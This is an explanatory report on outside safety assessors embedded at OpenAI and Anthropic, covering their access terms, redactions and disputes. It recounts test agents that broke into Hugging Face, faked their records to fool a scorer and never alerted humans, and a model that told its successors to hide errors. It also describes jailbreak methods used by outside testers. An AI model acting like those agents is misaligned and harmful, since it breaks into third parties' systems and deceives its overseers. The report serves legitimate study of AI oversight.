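OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four agreements on 16 November and came with protocols for all four, covering scope, the secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. How much they get varies widely.

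Apollo Research has the broadest brief. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group says it will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. It will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
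4. If a model did reason about it, that reasoning would be detectable.

The concern has precedent. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI itself had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

METR will look for misbehaviour only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), METR can decide what to investigate within that run and how to test the model. A second assessment would check whether OpenAI's monitors recognise bad behaviour, but the two sides had not agreed on its scope.

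Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests to learn how well they catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Researchers from Goodfire, which works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will monitor training runs and help debug them. The researchers' main audience is OpenAI's staff.

The table compares these four agreements with Anthropic's. "Common rules" means the protocols OpenAI published for all four assessors, and a dash marks a point the announcements leave open.

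| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | – | Five-year spending plan |
| Team | Six people | – | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | – | – |
| Models and records | Selected models and saved versions from training; relevant code, data and training logs | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Access "comparable to an employee's", details to follow |
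| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | – | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | – | Direct conversations with employees |
| Attestation | Apollo needs one to publish what staff said, unless it can establish the point independently | Common rules | Common rules | Common rules | – |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Anthropic may comment on and approve reports by firms new to it |
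| Right to describe the limits | Yes, including refused attestations and the effect of redactions | Can disclose major redactions, by OpenAI's October account | Yes, including every request for access and the answer | Can disclose major redactions, by OpenAI's October account | – |
| Money and conflicts | Common rules on disclosure and cool-off periods | Takes no money from AI companies | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and screens staff for conflicts | OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company | Anthropic pays; the companies have a joint business group |
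| Who settles disputes | Common rules | Common rules | OpenAI's contact person, then executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Common rules | – |

Mother Jones objected that a developer subject to a truly independent investigation could not set different terms for each assessor. The magazine has a point, since the developer can impose the strictest terms on its most inquisitive assessor. But some variation is sensible. Transluce needs to see a set of tests and their results to judge the tests' quality, but it has little use for the details of a training run.

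### Where a finding can get lost

A developer can keep a finding out of an assessor's report without falsifying anything, by limiting what the assessor can examine. Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI. If a model tried to disable a monitor in March and the agreed period started in April, Apollo could search thoroughly and accurately report that it found nothing. Its main protection is the right to publish the limits of its work, including the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce has gone further and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to provide the March logs, readers would then know that the report couldn't rule out an incident that month.

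Assessors particularly need past training data. A model might score perfectly on a test of whether it resists being shut down, either because it accepts shutdown or because its developer trained it on something very like the test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another evaluator, who says that only access to training data and logs can show which explanation is right. Apollo will get the training data relevant to subversion, and OpenAI has a say in what counts as relevant.

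OpenAI may also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This is a good clause, but very hard to enforce. An embarrassing training log is nearly always proprietary too, so OpenAI could truthfully cite intellectual property whatever its real motive, and Apollo would have to guess at that motive without seeing the log.

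The rules on staff conversations may also discourage employees from raising concerns. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Follow-up questions about confidential matters also go through the company. An unlisted engineer who thinks her team switched off a monitor to save time would therefore have to let OpenAI know she wants to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after disputes that partly concerned their dealings with outsiders, so she might well keep quiet. If she did, a clause on redaction wouldn't help, because Apollo would never hear her concern.

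If she is on the list and tells Apollo about the monitor, Apollo would still need independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records, or an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, because journalists who read "OpenAI would not confirm a statement about its monitors" would probably ask what the statement was. But the public would still not learn that the monitor was off. The rule is also defensible, because employees misremember things and pass on rumours, and a company should have some chance to correct errors before they appear in an official-looking report.

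Redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. Apollo might publish that training gave a model an incentive to hide its mistakes, with the examples and figures blacked out. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge the finding, but other researchers could not check the reasoning and would have to take Apollo's word for it. This may be tolerable for a group with a strong reputation, but it would be a bad basis for trusting an unknown firm.

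Transluce works under a stricter limit. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says it is not allowed to publish any results on internal-only models. The newest and most capable model is usually internal for a while. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, its public report could cover only released models, though it could say that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would receive more than the Illinois Act guarantees to state officials, but it is part of OpenAI's governance and has no duty to tell the public.

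Delaying publication can be enough to suppress a finding. OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", a practice from computer security in which a researcher tells a company about a flaw and waits before publishing, so that criminals can't exploit it in the meantime. Waiting makes sense for a flaw in a monitor, but much less for a finding that a safety case was weak, because the developer might release the model during the wait.

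The most familiar worry is money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, devices and a desk, while Accenture earns fees from Anthropic, a customer it will want to keep. Paying an auditor isn't disqualifying in itself, since every listed company does it, but accounting has rules and regulators to back the auditor. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down. The comparison to contract work seems fair, given whom Goodfire's findings are for. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as a check on the company.

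METR has the fewest financial conflicts of interest of the group, and says that neither AI companies nor the people who run them fund its work. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence too, pointing to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. Stricter contracts won't change the fact that people who know enough to evaluate frontier models tend to have friends, former colleagues or donors in common with those who build them.

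When an assessor and OpenAI disagree, OpenAI decides the outcome. Transluce must first take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at the company. It can then escalate to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly if that isn't enough. This partly meets the open letter's demand for access to the board. The procedure doesn't include an arbitrator, regulator or court of the assessor's choosing. Transluce's published terms also don't mention protection against retaliation, which the letter asked for. An assessor who loses a dispute can accept the result, complain publicly or leave.

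### "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from the three dismissed researchers, who recently worked on the programme's subject inside OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni published in October, urged the company's safety bodies to keep Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access for auditors. It also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for giving auditors much narrower access. After the November announcement, Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that auditors were negotiating over small improvements to access in the week he left. He had asked colleagues why, since Altman had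 already publicly promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

The three have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but its other critics had no such history. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' scopes were very narrow and only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff "help you find your blind spots". The policy lawyer Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow, but described the collaborations as reasonable first steps. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

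The main disagreement is over whether assessors should be "hired to do a specific job", which Korbak opposes. OpenAI has invited outsiders to answer particular questions, such as whether its alignment tests are good enough. The open letter's signatories wanted people who could look around freely and notice if OpenAI was asking the wrong questions. With a narrow assignment, assessors can finish in six weeks, the company can protect everything else, and readers can tell exactly which claim was checked. But the July breakout surprised OpenAI, and narrow assignments aren't designed to find problems the company hasn't anticipated. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is there to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is Transluce's planned return in 2027, when it hopes to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

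OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns. She also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for turning informal remarks into statements. Ahmad defended the access as deep in the areas that matter, covering some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the September agreement between AI companies and President Trump, rather than as the fulfilment of Altman's pledge.

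No regulator or standards body has laid down rules for embedded assessors, as Anthropic observed in September, but evaluators had already drafted some. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. In October METR said that independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI could have adopted either as a starting point. The lack of such rules also explains little about Altman's pledge, since his comparison with an employee was fairly clear.

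### Apollo's complaint in December

Apollo signed while saying that the terms fell short. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo still called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. At the start of December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

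OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access that the company planned to give. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports his reply in most detail. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the talks were still open. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far by computing power, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

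Both men could be describing the same arrangement. OpenAI planned Apollo's work in two stages, and the first might start with a single run. But a single run can't support most of what Apollo set out to check. Checking its third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, requires records of how staff use the models day to day. Apollo also wants to know whether a model tries to subvert its successors, which involves at least two models. With one run, Apollo could say something useful about whether that stage of that model's training rewarded deception. OpenAI gave METR roughly the same scope, so two of its four assessors would be doing similar work.

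Outside experts told TechCrunch that the limit would keep Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act on their makers' goals. Researchers at Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for the task. They expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. OpenAI could still truthfully say that an independent assessor had spent four months inside the company and found no evidence of subversion. The most informative part of Apollo's report would then be its list of questions it couldn't assess.

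Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has turned Apollo down or just not opened the next set of records yet. Apollo's right to explain its limits let it complain during the work, when more access could still make a difference. The complaint also drew a public rebuke from an executive at OpenAI, which decides on that access. As of 5 December the talks were still open, neither company had announced new terms, and Apollo's final report had no date. Publishing a list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers, as Transluce has promised to do, would settle much of the argument.

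## What have invited reviewers found, and what were they not shown?

Invited reviewers have learned a good deal, even though the developers limited their questions and could cut their evidence. In August 2026 three outside researchers reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that some agents had learned to falsify their own records. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and said the company's public risk report had understated the speed-up. Both reviews gave readers little information about causes. The reviewers at OpenAI could not examine how the main model came to behave as it did, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence about progress at Anthropic.

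### From a hacking test to a real break-in

In July OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, which gives each AI agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

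The trouble started with a defect in the test. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI. On 8 July one agent posted a request for help there in folder names, which the others could read. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and eventually about 1,200 sent over 70,000 messages and files.

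The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have passed by submitting the right one. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts (the records of each agent's actions and reasoning) for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running that check, but hundreds of agents spent days devising ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

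On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server release private files. By that afternoon another agent could run its own code on the company's servers, and the agents then reached private databases and code. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

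### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed terms on 29 July. The reviewers would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

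The parties had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI extended this to three visits after the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Evidence supplied by the end | What the reviewers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 selected transcripts; the full message board, late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they had little time and did not know how complete the data were |
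| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with answers about how OpenAI had chosen them | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their co-operation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90 per cent of activity on the board | A full chronology, the agents' large joint projects, and the faked records |

The reviewers found the gap during their second visit. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could match only three of the 15. OpenAI matched three more by searching harder, then repeated the exercise on a larger sample and concluded that the reviewers had transcripts for roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It had chosen which transcripts to share by searching for signs of intrusion. For the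 third visit, it supplied every transcript that matched a search for use of the main board, and the reviewers could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

This is a good argument for letting reviewers describe the limits of their data. OpenAI at first declined a request for broader datasets because collecting them would take too long, and the reviewers agreed to go ahead as long as they could state what was missing. In their next draft, they warned that they might have missed important events. A week later, OpenAI had most of the data ready. Without the third visit, the public report would not have mentioned the agents' success in faking their records.

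### What the transcripts showed

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one internal model, which OpenAI describes as a research prototype not intended for release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with the filters that normally block hacking requests switched off for the test.

OpenAI gave the reviewers the agents' raw "chain of thought", the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In it, agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent refused to take part. Another, apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face, blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would mean tricking a real person. The reviewers searched every transcript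 for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents faked entries by appearing to run one command while running another, or by making up output. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. The reviewers found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people.

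That last finding is weaker than it looks. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another's summary of an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face under an innocuous label did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that Sol lied in its analysis. The number of agents on the board is much more reliable, since it came from a plain text search.

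### What the reviewers could not ask

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. This left out May, when agents in training had already begun using unauthorised message boards, and the days after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The terms also excluded an important question about events within the period. On 4 July agents used Artifactory so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and on 6 July moved to a fresh copy of the store. It approved a restart the next day. The agents still shared one Artifactory, and by the evening of 8 July they had a new message board. An outsider would ask who approved the restart and what they knew, but the reviewers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI examined the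 failure of its safeguards itself, and engaged advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

The reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they so readily took orders from one another. Following this up was outside the review's scope. The reviewers also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers had no access to it either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out obvious experiments, such as running the same tasks with an explicit ban on touching outside systems and counting how many agents attacked anyway.

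### Redactions and a footnote

The reviewers could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, so the reviewers paraphrased the others and marked the parts they were unsure of. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Even so, readers judging for themselves whether the agents understood what they were doing have to rely partly on METR's paraphrases.

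OpenAI's comments also covered more than secrets, and the reviewers changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that they feared deterring future invitations, which also affected their judgement calls while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR deserves credit for printing this footnote. Most discussion of auditors' independence is about fees, but METR charged none and instead needs OpenAI to invite it back. The footnote doesn't identify which passages would otherwise have been harsher, so readers can't correct for the effect. Cotra was blunter when writing for herself. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get.

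Anthropic's treatment of METR suggests that a reviewer can criticize a developer without losing access. In May, METR (2026) published a review saying that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR said that the report's staff survey had problems with its sample size and framing and offered little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than before.

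### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The concern is that if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has safeguards ready.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, figures on computing power, spending on AI agents, internal staff surveys and Anthropic's own analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

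METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It allows for a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and members of the METR team disagreed with one another. Much of the published case for this estimate relies on an index Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one measure. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

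METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason for the current speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain.

An outsider working from public models could not have produced METR's 1.9 figure. It is higher than the 1.7-fold speed-up reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

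Access also gave METR estimates from informal Slack polls, in which staff with the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and an engineer writing code 12 times as fast doesn't make the company 12 times as fast.

### The missing evidence

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

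The clearest example is METR's report that it saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This may be the most important claim in the assessment, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and that it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the claim, so other researchers can't check it for a bottleneck that METR missed. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

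Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

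The safety half of this argument is better than most appeals to trade secrecy. If a particular training method explains the speed-up, publishing it could help every competitor. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government agency or a second evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Lighter reviews run into this problem much less. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Anthropic presumably had less to protect because the review contained so little raw data.

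### Two versions of one risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also included the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR found that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

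A speed-up of 1.97 is indeed not yet a factor of two, but a reader of the public sentence would probably imagine something like 1.4 and would not know that the company considered two plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Since Anthropic decides when its own thresholds are met, an outsider who can read the private draft and publish a different opinion is a real check, even with most of the evidence blacked out.

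### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety teams. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

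OpenAI says an investigation confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Its research leaders added to this on 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter, and denied that the three were fired for raising safety concerns. They also said the company generally keeps individual employment matters private and that a public exchange would not be productive.

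Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

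Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

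Both sides could be describing the same conversations. A technical contact has to explain to outsiders how a dataset was built, and he could easily mention a detail that a manager later decides was secret. It's also possible that one of the three did something much worse, or that OpenAI wanted to get rid of three outspoken critics. OpenAI has not publicly identified a document, a date or a rule, and Balesni has invited it to raise any specific concerns with the researchers directly. thezvi notes that most outside commentators side with the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record.

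The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals. The three wrote that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid. Wang took the message to be that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI replied that many of its researchers work productively with such groups and that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. That is a reasonable policy, but employees can't tell what counts as a good-faith mistake if they don't know what their dismissed colleagues did.

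The Hugging Face investigation depended on OpenAI's researchers, who explained how the company had chosen the transcripts. Several also told the reviewers that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The Illinois whistleblower protection wouldn't cover those conversations.

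## Can critics test AI models without the developer's permission?

Anyone can test a public AI model by opening an account, and researchers have found many serious flaws that way. But the terms they accept usually forbid the most revealing tests, and a developer that notices can close the account. American law makes it hard to win a lawsuit against a careful tester, though the cost of defending one is enough to deter people. European law will give researchers a legal claim to some of OpenAI's data from January 2027, but by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any application for non-public data from any platform.

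### What a customer can find out

The critic in the hypothetical case doubts a developer's claim that its model is highly resistant to misuse, and wants to test it with a few hundred hacking requests. She can reword a request that the model has refused, translate it, or split it into innocent-looking steps, and a short script can send them all overnight. If the developer sells fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), she can also check whether a small amount of it weakens the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released models by these methods. Some got harmful answers by asking in less widely used languages, and others used the developers' own fine-tuning services to remove safeguards without being detected.

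A critic who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, a separate filter or the website. The developer may also replace the model before anyone repeats her test.

### Closed accounts

A developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and its terms of service make that policy binding on every customer. Developers write these rules to stop criminals, but a critic's test requests look the same as a criminal's. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, whatever the tester's motive. The image generator Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

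Midjourney also suspended the most accounts. An artist who showed that its product reproduced copyrighted images repeatedly lost his account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues also knew of OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspending accounts during public-interest research, though they thought OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

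Suspended users may learn little about why they were blocked. In October 2026 OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been publishing posts about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit security flaws. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese guide to such bans, notes that by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the flag. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, an OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem. The researcher wasn't testing the model, but a filter that sensitive would presumably block testers too.

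This is difficult for developers because they can't see users' intentions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that Anthropic closed in 2026. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate work. Anthropic could not establish whether the users meant harm, but it judged that disguising their location and the purpose of their work was enough reason to close the accounts. Most people would probably have done the same. But a critic testing whether a model can be fooled also has to disguise her purpose.

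A suspension can halt every other project an academic runs on the same account. Longpre and colleagues report from informal discussions that testers chose milder attacks than they would have liked and shared sensitive findings only with personal contacts. The researchers admit that they spoke with people who had gone ahead anyway, so the discussions can't show how many others gave up.

### Could the developer sue her?

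The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or exceeds the authorisation she has. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds her authorisation by entering parts of a system that are closed to her, and that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose isn't enough. A critic who uses her own account to ask questions the developer forbids therefore looks fairly safe, although the Court left open whether a written rule alone can close off part of a system. Her position gets much worse if the developer bans her and she returns under another name. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

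Criminal prosecution is a smaller risk. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. But the department defines such research as work on a security flaw or vulnerability, so a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not qualify. The policy also doesn't stop a company from bringing a civil suit.

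A less obvious claim comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get round technical locks on copyrighted works. A developer could argue that its safeguards are such a lock and that a jailbreak gets round it. This seems a stretch, since a model that refuses to explain a hacking method isn't protecting a copyrighted work. But the Act allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation, so 300 successful jailbreaks could in theory cost a critic up to $750,000. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused researchers an exemption for work on bias and similar faults in generative AI. The reasoning was partly reassuring for critics, because the Copyright Office thought that researchers' problems came mainly from the platforms' control over access and had little to do with section 1201. A separate exemption for security research runs until October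 2027.

Breach of contract is the developer's easiest claim to make, because the critic accepted the terms and broke them, but it is usually worth little. The developer has to prove a loss, and a few hundred prompts that the critic paid for cost it almost nothing. Bad publicity costs it more, but American courts are reluctant to award damages for that unless the critic has said something false.

A developer would probably lose most of these cases, but a doctoral student can't afford two years of legal fees to defend one. Companies do make such claims. After the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

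### The safe harbour proposal and what became of it

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to penalise good-faith testers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Similar promises, known as safe harbours, already protected many people who look for security holes in ordinary software.

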